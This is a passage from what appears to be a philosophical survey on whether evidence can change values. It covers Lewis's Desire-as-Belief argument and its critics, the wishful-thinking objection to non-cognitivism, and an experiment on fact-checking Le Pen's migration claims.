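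Eventually the division has to stop at outcomes described in every respect that matters to her, and evidence can't change the values of those outcomes by changing an average. The formula doesn't explain the change in Price's Englishman, who gave up his approval of burning heretics when he saw a burning. We can assign him one set of numbers before the burning and another after it, but no rule connects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that standard decision theory has no means of describing a person's reasons for her preferences. Mara's −10 might record a plain aversion to pain or her belief that pain is bad.

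### Desire as belief

If the numbers represent beliefs about what is good, then evidence about what is good might change even basic values. Lewis tried to refute a simple version of this idea. He was a Humean about motivation, which means he thought people act only to serve their desires, in light of their beliefs. His opponents, the anti-Humeans, think that some beliefs about what would be good bring a desire with them. On their view, someone who really believes it would be good to help an old woman across the street must have some desire to help her.

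Lewis put the opposing view into decision theory as the Desire-as-Belief thesis:

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A* is good).

The thesis is that a rational person desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. This requires measuring desirability on a scale from 0 to 1 and treating goodness as all or nothing. Lewis regarded this as a harmless simplification, and also argued against a version with degrees of goodness. Ruth Weintraub pointed out that the thesis has to be about rational people, because ordinary people so often fail to want what they believe is good that a thesis about them could be refuted without a proof.

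Lewis's argument matters to others besides anti-Humeans. Williams observes that some expressivists think believing a thing good is just valuing it in a certain way, and they too will want desires to match beliefs about what is good. Graham Oddie argued that cognitivists should care even if they think a person can believe something good and not want it. They may still hold up as an ideal someone whose desires match her judgements of value, and if Lewis is right, no rational person can stay in that condition. Oddie thought Lewis's argument was unsound, but that if it were sound it would come as near as any argument could to refuting realism about value.

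### The refutation

Lewis published a complicated proof in "Desire as Belief" (1988). The simpler proof below is from his "Desire as Belief II" (1996).

1. Suppose that Desire-as-Belief is true of a rational person both before and after she learns something.
2. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how desirable *A* is. This assumption is called Invariance.
3. Once she has learned *A*, her credence that *A* is good is *P*(*A* is good given *A*). By Desire-as-Belief, this is now the desirability of *A*.
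4. By Invariance, the desirability of *A* is still what it was before, namely *P*(*A* is good). So *P*(*A* is good given *A*) = *P*(*A* is good), which means that her credence that *A* is good must be independent of whether *A* is true.
5. But a person whose credences meet this condition can learn something after which they no longer meet it.

Invariance looks plausible given Jeffrey's formula. The weights are already credences given *A*, so learning *A* doesn't change them. If Mara learns that the restaurant has boiled the lobster, her credence that it hurt is still 0.8, and the average is still −7.6.

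To illustrate the last step, let *A* be "the town bans live boiling". In this example, Mara doesn't know how the council voted and is undecided about whether a ban would be good. She thinks the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Then a friend who knows both answers tells her only that at least one of two claims is true, *A* or the claim that a ban would be good.

| Possibility | Before | After |
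|---|---|---|
| The ban passed, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ban passed, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ban failed, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ban failed, and it wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first the probability that the ban is good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that the ban passed. After the friend speaks, the probability that it is good is 2/3, but the probability given that it passed is still 1/2. Desire-as-Belief now requires Mara to desire the ban to degree 2/3. If she then learns that it passed, Desire-as-Belief requires her to desire it to degree 1/2, but Invariance rules out any change in her desire from that news.

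Hájek and Pettit (2004) argue in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weakening the thesis so that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If Mara had started with a credence of 0.1 in each claim, independently, her friend's remark would have raised her probability that the ban is good to about 0.53, but her probability that it is good given that it passes would have stayed at 0.1. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) reached a related result in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

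The friend's remark is an odd thing to learn, and Williams thinks this is the natural place to resist the argument. Perhaps a rational person should conditionalize on whatever she learns, but it doesn't follow that she could learn any given claim on its own. It is hard to think of evidence from which Mara could learn that either the ban passed or it would have been good, without learning more about one or the other. But people do get mixed information about facts and values, for instance from the tone of a headline, so a defender of Desire-as-Belief would have to say which mixtures are impossible and why.

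### Expected goodness

Other critics say that anti-Humeans need not accept Desire-as-Belief, the view Lewis attacked. Weintraub (2007) and Daskal (2010) both argue that it misstates the anti-Humean position and that a more sensible version would survive. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) says this has been the usual reply to Lewis, though he thinks it does little for people who worry about realism.

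A case in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) supports the complaint. You are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so Desire-as-Belief implies that the desirability of saving her is close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be close to 2, but no credence can be greater than 1. If six friends were in the water and each rescue mattered equally, your credence that it would be good to save Ann could be no higher than 1/6, the chance that a fair die lands on six.

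Suppose, as Stefánsson and Bradley do, that you have a credence of 0.9 that rescuing Ann would be good, and 0.95 that rescuing both her and a second friend would be. Desire-as-Belief then implies that you should want to save both only slightly more than you want to save Ann alone. We could defend this result by insisting that saving both is only slightly better than saving one. But most people who had pulled one friend out would go to great lengths to save the other, and that doesn't seem irrational. The example shows that Lewis's simplification leaves something out. How much a person wants something depends on how good she thinks it would be, as well as on how sure she is that it would be good at all.

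Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that allows for this. He said that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. To work out the desirability of *A*, we multiply each possible degree of goodness by its probability given *A*, and add up the results. Suppose a world where the restaurant boils a lobster and hurts it is good to degree −10, and one where boiling doesn't hurt it is good to degree +2. If Mara gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, her expectation of good from boiling is −7.6. The arithmetic is the same as in Jeffrey's formula, but the numbers now stand for how good Mara takes each outcome to be. Humeans and anti-Humeans can both use this formula even if they disagree about what makes an outcome good.

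The friend's remark about the ban does not refute Broome's thesis, because the thesis is about the probability that the world is good given *A*, not the probability that *A* is good. These are easy to confuse, but Lewis had shown in 1976, in work on conditionals, that outside trivial cases no single claim has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Broome concluded that we should not treat the two as the same.

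Campbell thinks Desire-as-Belief itself forces us to treat them as the same. Let *H* be "something good is the case". *H* would trivially be good, so by Desire-as-Belief it has a desirability of 1, and its denial has a desirability of 0. From this and Jeffrey's way of averaging, he derives that *P*(*A* is good) equals *P*(*H* given *A*). If so, the table misrepresents the situation, because a credence already conditional on *A* can't change when Mara learns *A*, and no remark from a friend could open a gap.

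But there may then be no such claim as "*A* is good" for anyone to believe, given Lewis's result about conditionals. Campbell grants that Lewis could say this, but replies that it would be a different argument and that it rests on a disputed result. That reply is fair, but it does little to help someone who wanted desires to match an ordinary belief.

### Whether learning a thing changes its value

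Invariance has also been challenged. On Jeffrey's usual scale, a claim that is bound to be true, such as "either it will rain or it won't", has a desirability of 0, because hearing it tells you nothing new. "Either you will survive today or you won't" is also bound to be true, so the desirabilities of surviving and of dying, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0. Suppose surviving is 100 units better than dying. If your chances are even, surviving has a desirability of +50 and dying −50. If you are 99.9% sure that you will survive, surviving has a desirability of only +0.1 and dying −99.9. Once you are certain of something, its desirability is 0, however much you wanted it.

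On this scale, learning that *A* is true usually changes how desirable *A* is, so Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that Invariance conflicts with the theory Lewis was using. They find the same idea about desire in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't yet have. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Stefánsson notes that Jeffrey himself had accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

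An objectivist about ethics may protest that surviving the day doesn't become less good as it becomes more likely. This seems to be part of what bothered Weintraub and Daskal. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that only the numbers change. Surviving always ranks above dying, by the same 100 units in this example, and that ranking can be fully objective.

But this answer leaves Lewis a reply. If the ranking and the distances stay the same, we could measure desirability on a fixed scale, as the calculations about Mara did, and Invariance would then hold. Desire-as-Belief seems to need such a scale, since it sets the value of what is certainly bad at 0 and the value of what is certainly good at 1. Stefánsson and Bradley make this last point when they discuss Ann and Bob. They mention letting the value of a certain truth vary, but set that option aside. So the conflict with Jeffrey's usual scale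 probably isn't enough on its own to defeat the argument.

Their other objection is to Lewis's reason for thinking that the value of a fully described outcome had to stay fixed. He said that such a description already includes what is good, so we don't need to consult our own opinions. His example was a world in which pain is the only good and we are all about to suffer horribly for ever. He valued this case highly, because pain is good in it by hypothesis, but gave it almost no credence. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that for this argument to work in general, a complete description would have to include a verdict on itself, such as "lobsters suffer, the council voted no, and it would be good if all of this, including this sentence, were true". We can accept that there are claims about what is good without accepting that there are claims like that.

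Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show how to do without them. They describe each possible world with two states, one for the facts and one for what is good or bad. If a person's credences about the two are independent and she learns only facts, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold indefinitely, at least where the belief about what is good has no factual content. Hearing the friend's remark about the ban doesn't count as learning only facts.

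On this construction, however, the protected beliefs about value are those that factual evidence can't change. A verdict on an outcome with all its facts specified, including any pain, is a better candidate than "Boiling lobsters is good", because how good boiling is depends partly on whether it hurts. No amount of evidence from shocking lobsters would make Mara revise that verdict. The thesis is then consistent, but factual evidence can't change her basic values, just as Hume thought.

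Bradley and List agree with Lewis that three claims can't all be true: desire always matches belief about what is desirable (Desire-as-Belief), learning that something is true never changes the desire for it (Invariance), and whether a thing is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable. But they doubt that anyone wants to hold all three. Humeans will reject Desire-as-Belief. Its defenders can either deny the correlations, as in the construction with pairs, or accept them and give up Invariance. Giving up Invariance seems reasonable to Bradley and List, because if learning that the ban passed is evidence about whether it is good, we should expect the strength of Mara's desire for it to change.

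### Letting "good" vary

Lewis assumed that "*A* is good" is the same claim whoever considers it and whatever they have learned. Hájek and Pettit propose dropping this assumption. Just as "here" refers to different places when different people use it, "good" might refer to different things depending on the speaker's state of mind. When the friend's remark shifts Mara's credences, the claim she expresses with "the ban is good" may shift too, in just the way needed to keep her belief and desire matched.

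Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. However strongly a person desires *A*, we can usually find some claim they believe to the same degree, perhaps one about the weather, but it would be arbitrary to call it the claim that *A* is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories make "good" depend on the speaker for independent reasons. On the subjectivist theory, for example, "the ban is good" means that the speaker approves of it. Hájek and Pettit also argue that expressivists are committed to something similar, because people call a thing good only when they believe they approve of it. Many expressivists would reject this, since they distinguish expressing an attitude from reporting one.

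The reply is more convincing for "right". Many consequentialists say that the right action for a person is the one with the best expected results, given her credences. What is right for Mara then changes when she reads the findings about lobsters. Ordering the lobster may have been right for her before she read them and wrong afterwards.

A familiar problem for subjectivism is that Jane and Eric, who differ about eating meat, do not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss. This reply works well when the difference comes from information that one of them lacks, but less well when they care about different things.

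The reply keeps desire and belief equal at every moment, but it also makes it harder to say what Mara's evidence was evidence for. We wanted to know whether the experiments counted against what she used to think. If "boiling lobsters is fine" expressed one claim before she read about them and another afterwards, her credence in the sentence has fallen, but it doesn't follow that she found evidence against the claim she used to accept.

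### A different decision theory

In Jeffrey's evidential theory, an action's value depends on what doing it would be evidence for. Causal decision theorists rate an action by what it would bring about. The two approaches lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it is full. But your choice can't change what is in it, so causal theorists say you should take both.

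Lewis was a causal theorist about what to do, but he thought Jeffrey's measure was right for desirability. If you woke the day after facing Newcomb's problem with no memory of your choice, and you cared only about money, you would probably hope to find that you had taken one box. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory. As Williams explains their case, it is strange that you could desire, all things considered, that you take one box, have this entirely in your power, and yet be rational in taking both.

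Lewis's proof fails if desirability is understood causally, because Invariance no longer holds. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes might be worth a great deal before you choose, because the closed box may well be full. Once you learn that you have taken both, you are almost certain that the closed box was empty, so taking both is worth little more than a thousand dollars.

Williams replies that this does not solve the anti-Humeans' problem. For people who know all the relevant objective chances, a causal theorist will usually say that the probability of a result if they acted is just its chance given the act. We can then construct the same table with chances in place of credences, and the contradiction returns. It also returns on another standard formulation, for people who are certain how things depend causally on what they do.

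Williams found one formulation on which desire can match belief. It uses the probability of counterfactual claims, interpreting "*A* is good" as "if *A* were the case, things would be good". But he thinks it gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets if you let him flip a fair coin a huge number of times, but you go to hell if every flip comes up heads. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some theories of counterfactuals, it is simply true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time, so under this formulation hell gets no weight and you should play. Someone could blame those theories of counterfactuals and keep the formulation. But Stefánsson and Bradley point out that their case of Ann and Bob in the water refutes the simple causal thesis just as it does Lewis's original.

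Byrne and Hájek offered two other ways to resist Lewis's argument, though they also proved a stronger version of his result. The first is that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised reasoners. The second is that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe. Neither reply is easy to assess in general, but the second fits the difficulty about Mara's −10, which could represent either an aversion or a belief.

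### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that if a rational person can learn mixed claims like the friend's, and Invariance holds, the strength of her desire for a thing can't always equal her credence in one fixed claim that the thing is good. Desires can still change with evidence about value. On Broome's thesis, anything that changes how much good Mara expects from boiling lobsters changes how much she ought to want it.

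This includes evidence about which things are good, if there is any. Suppose Mara is sure that boiling hurts lobsters but unsure whether their pain matters. She has a credence of 0.5 that a world where lobsters are boiled is good to degree −10, and 0.5 that it is good to degree +2. The expected goodness of boiling is then −4. If a philosopher convinced her that pain matters whoever feels it, the expected goodness would fall to −10, though she had learned nothing new about lobsters. Decision theory allows this change, but it doesn't supply the philosopher's argument or show that the argument would be evidence of anything.

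Stefánsson and Bradley think the dispute over Desire-as-Belief is not really between Humeans and their opponents. They read Desire-as-Belief as a claim about what rationality requires, and a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, said in 1994 that Humeans need not deny this. Humeans deny instead that the belief and the desire are one state, or that nobody could have the belief without the desire. An anti-Humean can give up Lewis's equation and keep some other fixed connection between belief and desire, such as Broome's.

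The same goes for the dispute about whether values are objective. We can read "good" in the formulas as "satisfies my considered desires", and many subjectivists would say that an ideally rational person wants things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. If Lewis's proof worked, it would be as awkward for these subjectivists as for a moral realist. The truth of Desire-as-Belief would not have established that values are objective, though Lewis thought it would. Every claim that something is good might be false, as error theorists hold, and a rational person who knew this would, by Lewis's equation, desire nothing.

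## Whether a change of approval can justify a factual belief

People expect facts to influence attitudes, but they are more suspicious when attitudes influence factual beliefs. Suppose a friend shamed Mara into disapproving of boiling lobsters, and she concluded from her disapproval that lobsters feel pain. We would think she had reasoned backwards. Non-cognitivists can easily explain why. On their view, disapproval doesn't represent anything about lobsters, so it isn't a reason to believe anything about them.

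Yet some reasoning from a moral judgement to a fact seems good. Suppose Mara's mother tells her that if boiling lobsters is wrong, her great-aunt Ruth never did it. Mara trusts her mother but has no idea what Ruth cooked. Later she decides that boiling lobsters is wrong, and infers that Ruth never boiled one. If a moral judgement is a belief, Mara has inferred a third belief from two others. If it is an attitude, she seems to have formed a belief about what Ruth cooked because her feelings changed. This is awkward for anyone who separates attitudes from beliefs, since a new attitude should never be a reason to believe a fact.

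### Edgar and the liars

Dorr (2002), in *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, based an objection to non-cognitivism on inferences like this. Hengst (2022) quotes his example in *Expressing Moral Belief*. Edgar's teachers, whom he regards as authorities on such things, tell him that if lying is wrong, liars face punishment in the afterlife. They have taught him nothing about whether lying is wrong, and he is inclined to think it's fine if you can get away with it. He has no evidence or opinion about what happens to liars. Then he reads a philosophy book, reflects on his moral commitments, and comes to accept that lying is wrong. He concludes that liars face punishment, and would drop that belief if he gave up either premise.

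Long, in *Non-Cognitivism and the Problem of Moral-Based Epistemic Reasons*, sets out Dorr's argument roughly like this:

1. Before Edgar accepted that lying is wrong, it would have been irrational for him to believe that liars face punishment.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, only an attitude changed when he accepted that lying is wrong.
3. If it was irrational to believe something before, a change of attitude alone can't make it rational.
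4. So if non-cognitivism is true, it is still irrational for Edgar to believe that liars face punishment.
5. But it isn't irrational.

It follows that non-cognitivism is false.

The first premise is given in the story. The third rests on Dorr's principle that only a change in a person's evidence or "cognitive states" can make a belief rational that wasn't rational before. Adjusting one belief to fit others is often sensible, but adjusting beliefs to fit desires and feelings is wishful thinking. Dorr asks whether people should ever fit their factual beliefs to their moral views, as they sometimes do. He allows feelings the more modest role of prompting us to look at the evidence again. For example, a parent's fear for a feverish child is a good reason to take her temperature, but not to conclude that she has meningitis.

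Dorr's objection is meant to work even if non-cognitivists can solve the older Frege–Geach problem. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, it is unclear what the same words contribute to "if lying is wrong, liars face punishment", which people can accept without disapproving of lying. It is then also unclear why Edgar's argument is valid.

Allan Gibbard proposed an answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Roughly, he represents a person's view as the set of combinations of facts and standards that the person hasn't ruled out. Edgar's case has four combinations.

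| Combination | After his teachers' lesson | After the book |
|---|---|---|
| Standards forbid lying; liars face punishment | open | open |
| Standards forbid lying; liars go free | closed | closed |
| Standards permit lying; liars face punishment | open | closed |
| Standards permit lying; liars go free | open | closed |

The conditional rules out the second row, and accepting that lying is wrong rules out the last two. The only remaining row includes punishment, so Edgar can't coherently accept both premises and deny the conclusion.

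But Edgar could restore coherence by giving up a premise. Schroeder (2009), in *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking*, points out that someone can be committed to a conclusion without being justified in accepting it. Someone may accept "if the moon is made of green cheese, I'm a billy goat" only because he is sure that the moon isn't made of cheese. If he became convinced that it was, he should drop the conditional rather than conclude that he is a billy goat. A solution to the Frege–Geach problem would explain Edgar's commitment, but Dorr asks why it can be reasonable for him to meet that commitment by believing that the punishment will happen.

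Schroeder presents the problem as a dilemma. Non-cognitivists can either deny that Edgar's inference is ever rational, and so reject reasoning that looks perfectly good, or accept that it can be rational, and so seem to approve of wishful thinking. To avoid the dilemma, they need to explain every case in which the inference is intuitively rational, though the explanation may differ from case to case.

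### Looking for other evidence

Though a critic of non-cognitivism, David Enoch offered its defenders a reply in 2003. When Edgar comes to disapprove of lying, he can notice that he does, and his disapproval is an ordinary fact about him. Suppose he also has reason to believe that if he disapproves of lying, liars face punishment. He can then infer from these two factual beliefs that liars face punishment, without reasoning from an attitude.

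Enoch argued that whatever justifies the original conditional will also justify a factual conditional like this one. Suppose Edgar has somehow observed that many kinds of wrongdoing lead to punishment. He disapproved of each kind when he judged it wrong, so he has also observed that many things he disapproves of lead to punishment.

Schroeder replies that Edgar could use the same method to reach the remarkably arrogant conclusion that an act is wrong if and only if he disapproves of it. Edgar could also be mistaken about what he disapproves of. Suppose a therapist has convinced him that he disapproves of pornography, when he really doesn't, and he believes that people who look at it go unpunished. He then has a counterexample to "whatever I disapprove of leads to punishment" but none to "whatever is wrong leads to punishment". The same observations can also support one generalisation better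 than another. Watching a dozen eagles fly is good evidence that eagles fly but poor evidence that all birds do.

The most serious fault in Enoch's explanation is that it doesn't depend on whether Edgar had a good reason to start disapproving of lying. If a blow to the head had caused his disapproval, he could notice the disapproval just as easily and draw the same conclusion. Intuitively, he would not then be justified in believing anything about the afterlife.

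In Dorr's story, Edgar learned the conditional from his teachers rather than from observation. For testimony, Enoch uses the conditional that if the informants think lying is wrong, liars face punishment. This may help if Edgar trusts his teachers' moral judgement as well as his own, because he can then guess that they share his new view. But he may never have wondered what they think of lying, and that doesn't seem to make his inference any worse.

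Lenman (2003), in *Noncognitivism and Wishfulness*, relies on the evidence for the premises to justify the conclusion. In his main example, someone believes that Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments and that an act is wrong just in case it breaks them. This person infers that if it is wrong to look at a woman lustfully, Derek never does it. The person also believes that such looks break the commandments, so judges them wrong and concludes that Derek never looks at women that way. The moral judgement wasn't needed, because the conclusion follows from the factual premises that Derek never breaks the commandments and that lustful looks break them.

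This works for Derek, and it might work for Edgar with a few additions. Perhaps the book persuaded him that lying is wrong because it betrays people's trust, and perhaps his teachers know that every betrayal of trust leads to punishment. If Edgar knew both that lying betrays trust and that every betrayal leads to punishment, he could leave out the moral step. But his teachers told him only the conditional, so he can't use this argument.

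Lenman says that cognitivists too should doubt the inference when no factual route is available. Schroeder finds this surprising, and he seems right to. A factual route would be guaranteed in every case only if all justified moral judgements came from a general theory of which acts are wrong, stated in factual terms. Few people have such a theory. We can be confident that an act's wrongness depends on its other features without knowing exactly which ones. Some cognitivists also think that we know certain moral truths without inferring them from anything. And it can't be a general rule that an argument supports its conclusion only if a second argument also supports it, because then no argument would support anything.

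### Having a reason and using it

Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, tried to revive the debate. He draws on a distinction between having a justification for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief on the basis of that justification (doxastic justification). For example, a juror might hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty, but believe it only because of his haircut. She has propositional justification because she has the evidence, but she lacks doxastic justification because she doesn't base her belief on it.

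Patterson argues that Enoch and Lenman at best give Edgar an extra justification. Edgar still bases his belief that liars face punishment on his acceptance that lying is wrong, which is an attitude on the non-cognitivist view. If he also uses the factual argument, his belief rests only partly on that attitude, so there is less wishful thinking, but still some. Patterson adds that an argument Edgar could discover by introspection isn't one he already has.

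This is a strong objection to Enoch, but Lenman may have an answer. A treasurer who relies on last month's total is relying indirectly on the receipts she added up, even if she no longer remembers them. Someone who concludes that Derek never looks at women lustfully may similarly be relying on facts about Derek and the commandments, through a moral judgement that works like the treasurer's total. He used those facts to reach the judgement, so they aren't a spare justification. But this answer assumes that an attitude can carry a justification from one belief to another, which Dorr would deny.

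### Whether it is wishful thinking

"Wishful thinking" is a loaded name for what Edgar does. As Schroeder says, the ordinary wishful thinker believes something because he wants it to be true. But Edgar may have told hundreds of lies and find his conclusion terrifying. Dorr can answer that fears justify beliefs no better than wishes do. A man who feels worthless shouldn't conclude that nobody will come to his party. This man, though, has no premise connecting his feeling with his guests, whereas Edgar has been told that the wrongness of lying is connected with punishment.

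Mabrito (2013) thinks that this difference is enough to answer Dorr, provided that non-cognitivists can solve the Frege–Geach problem. Guan (2014) describes his main example in *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism*. Jennifer is in line for a promotion and has no idea whether she will get it. Then her circumstances change so that she badly needs the money, and she starts to believe that she will be promoted. A principle that doesn't mention attitudes can explain what is wrong with this: a person gains a justification for a belief only if she comes to accept claims that entail it or gets evidence that supports it. Jennifer has done neither. Edgar has come to accept two claims that entail his conclusion, so the principle doesn't count against him.

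Patterson objects that the principle is false if it concerns how a person comes to hold a belief on a good basis. A dogmatist might believe something for no reason, and later base her belief on good reasons that she had all along. But she would then already have had a justification in Patterson's first sense. His version of the principle is about people who start without one, so she isn't a counterexample. Patterson argues more convincingly that a principle about merely having a justification doesn't explain how Edgar can properly base his belief on an attitude. Mabrito's principle also states only what a person needs in order to gain a justification. Edgar could meet it by accepting both premises for no reason.

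According to Guan, Mark Budolfson argues that Dorr's talk of evidence is ambiguous. If evidence means observations, Edgar gets none about the afterlife from a philosophy book, even if his moral judgement is a belief. But he may not need any. Suppose your host tells you that the key is under the mat if 223 is a prime number. You do the arithmetic, find that it is, and conclude that the key is there, without observing anything new about the house. If evidence instead means anything new that a person can reason from, non-cognitivists can say that Edgar has gained some, because he has accepted something that he didn't accept before.

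Dorr could reply that you found something out about 223, whereas on the non-cognitivist view Edgar only came to disapprove of something. This reply seems to identify the disagreement correctly. Guan thinks that a solution to the Frege–Geach problem would answer Dorr, but that the problem is harder than non-cognitivists had supposed. They have to explain both how an attitude can stand in logical relations to a belief and how it can help to justify one.

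Long thinks that Dorr's charge of wishful thinking is too mild. "I hope it will" is a bad reason to expect a proposal to succeed. But if you ask why anyone should believe that liars face punishment, "because boo to lying!" isn't a reason at all, or even a coherent answer, while "because lying is wrong" is at least coherent. Long concludes that moral claims can be offered as reasons for belief, and that non-cognitivists can't allow this.

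Long assumes that if "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude, it works in conversation just as "boo" does. But he also supposes, for the sake of argument, that non-cognitivists have solved the Frege–Geach problem, which means they can explain why "lying is wrong" fits after "if" and "boo to lying" doesn't. The same explanation might well show why "lying is wrong" fits after "because".

Long points out that if Edgar's reasoning is faulty, the fault begins when he accepts the conditional. He has no firm view then about lying or the afterlife, but he is already prepared to treat a good reason for thinking that lying is wrong as a reason for believing in the punishment. For non-cognitivists, that means treating a reason for disapproval as a reason for a factual belief. If this can be reasonable, his later inference seems reasonable too; otherwise, he should never have accepted what his teachers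 told him.

### If facts can justify attitudes

Hengst denies that only an attitude changed. Edgar presumably found something in the book that justified his disapproval, such as an account of the harm that lies do. Hengst thinks good reasoning can pass this justification on to the conclusion.

He supports this with an argument that contains no moral claims. Its premises are that if God exists, Jesus rose from the dead, and that God exists. Its conclusion is that Jesus rose from the dead. Three people accept the first premise on good authority. Bertrand then comes to believe in God for no reason, Anselm because he has witnessed what seems to be a miracle, and Pascal because he thinks belief is a good bet. All three have the same beliefs, but only Anselm has a reason that bears on whether the conclusion is true. Bertrand has no reason to believe it, and Pascal has at most a practical one.

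So a premise can be a belief and still fail to justify anything. Hengst concludes that a person needs the right kind of reason for each premise. The right kind of reason for a belief bears on its truth, and the right kind for disapproval bears on what is bad about the thing. If Edgar disapproves of lying because it does harm, he has the right kind of reason.

If a virus could kill a man, he has an excellent reason to want not to catch it, but that reason doesn't justify believing that he won't. Hengst replies that a requirement of rationality connects Edgar's premises with his conclusion, while no such requirement connects the man's desire with the belief.

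Such a requirement isn't always enough, as Hengst shows with a case uncomfortably close to his own proposal. Allan believes that if he dies in a car accident, his wife will be financially secure. He intends her to be secure but doesn't intend to die. Suppose, as a simplification, that rationality requires people who intend an end to intend what they believe would bring it about. Allan could meet this requirement by giving up the belief that his death would provide for his wife, which would be absurd. Hengst therefore adds, following John Broome, that a requirement to make our states of mind fit together doesn't permit every way of doing so. This lets Edgar reason forwards from his premises without letting Allan give up a belief because it clashes with his intentions.

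Hengst also looks for a simpler case in which an attitude justifies a belief. If you intend to stop at a red light, it seems reasonable to believe that you will stop, and "because I intend to" is a fair answer if someone asks why. But your intention will probably make you stop, so knowing about it gives you ordinary evidence of what you will do, whereas Edgar's disapproval doesn't make anyone punish liars. So the red-light example seems closer to Enoch's proposal than to the kind of inference Hengst wants to defend.

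His account also leaves out half of Edgar's argument, as he acknowledges. Non-cognitivists still have to say what kind of state someone is in when they accept "if lying is wrong, liars face punishment", and what would be a good reason for being in it. In Gibbard's terms, the teachers' testimony ruled out the row in which standards forbid lying and liars go free, but left open the row in which standards permit lying and liars go free. Ordinary evidence about the afterlife would show whether liars go free whatever the standards, so it would rule out both rows or neither. It is much harder to say what would justify ruling out only one.

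The non-cognitivist account has another gap if Edgar isn't certain. Suppose he is 90% confident of the conditional and 80% confident that lying is wrong. He should then think there is at most a 30% chance that either is false, and so be at least 70% confident that liars face punishment. To use this calculation, non-cognitivists need to say what it is to be 80% confident that lying is wrong. It can't just be the strength of his disapproval, because that also depends on how wrong he thinks lying is.

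Among non-cognitivist views, the mere-attitude reading is the most vulnerable to Dorr's objection. If facts can only cause disapproval and never justify it, Edgar's disapproval has no justification to pass on to his conclusion. Defenders of this reading can still use a factual argument when one is available, but otherwise they have to call both Edgar's inference and Mara's conclusion about Ruth irrational.

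Dorr aimed his objection at pure expressivists such as Blackburn and Gibbard, for whom accepting that lying is wrong involves no ordinary factual belief. They are better placed if they can show they are entitled to say that facts justify attitudes, because they can then distinguish an Edgar who changed his attitude for good reasons from one who changed it because he hit his head. Ayer, Stevenson and Hare described what moral language does more than what moral thoughts are, so the charge of wishful thinking doesn't quite apply to them. But Schroeder points out that adjusting one's beliefs to fit the commands one issues, or the influence one hopes to have, is no more rational than wishful thinking. Hybrid expressivists avoid the objection because on their view Edgar gains an ordinary belief along with his attitude. Expressivists about probability avoid it too. They may hold that thinking rain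 is 60% likely just is being 60% confident of rain, and nobody objects to basing one belief on how confident we are of something else.

Even a successful answer to Dorr could weaken the case for non-cognitivism. Disapproval would have to respond to reasons, allow for degrees of confidence, stand in logical relations to beliefs and help to justify factual conclusions. An argument from Hume's theory of motivation draws many people to non-cognitivism. It holds that moral judgements move us to act, that beliefs can't do this by themselves, and that moral judgements therefore aren't beliefs. If one state can both move Edgar to stop lying and justify his view of the afterlife, it becomes harder to say why that state couldn't be a belief.

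## What experiments on people show

Researchers can test whether facts change approval without settling what approval is. They usually divide people into groups at random, give one group a fact to read, and then ask everybody what they believe and what they favour. Since only chance decided who read the fact, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the reading. Such experiments bear most directly on whether evidence changes evaluative attitudes. It sometimes does, but attitudes usually change much less than beliefs.

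### Corrected beliefs and unmoved voters

*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 2,480 people of voting age in French regions where the far right was strong. It took place a month before the first round of the 2017 presidential election. One group read statements by the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen. She had said, for instance, that 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, and that men who leave their families behind want money and are not fleeing persecution. A second group read official figures, such as the UN refugee agency's estimate that men made up 58% of the migrants who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015. A third group read her statements and then the figures, and a control group read nothing. The table gives the differences from the control group in percentage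 points.

| What people read | Intend to vote for Le Pen | Think refugees come for economic reasons | Agree with Le Pen on immigration policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her statements | +5 | +13 | +5 |
| Her statements, then the figures | +5 | +7 | no clear change |
| The figures alone | +3, possibly chance | no clear change | no clear change |

People did learn the figures. Barrera and colleagues estimate that, among those who would otherwise have got the share of men wrong, the official number persuaded 52% if they read it alone and 37% if they had read Le Pen first. Yet people who saw her claims corrected were just as drawn to her as those who didn't. The five-point rise is statistically significant only after adjusting for how people had voted in 2012, so its size is uncertain. The correction did reduce her influence on people's opinions about refugees' motives, which are much more closely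 related to the corrected facts than a vote is.

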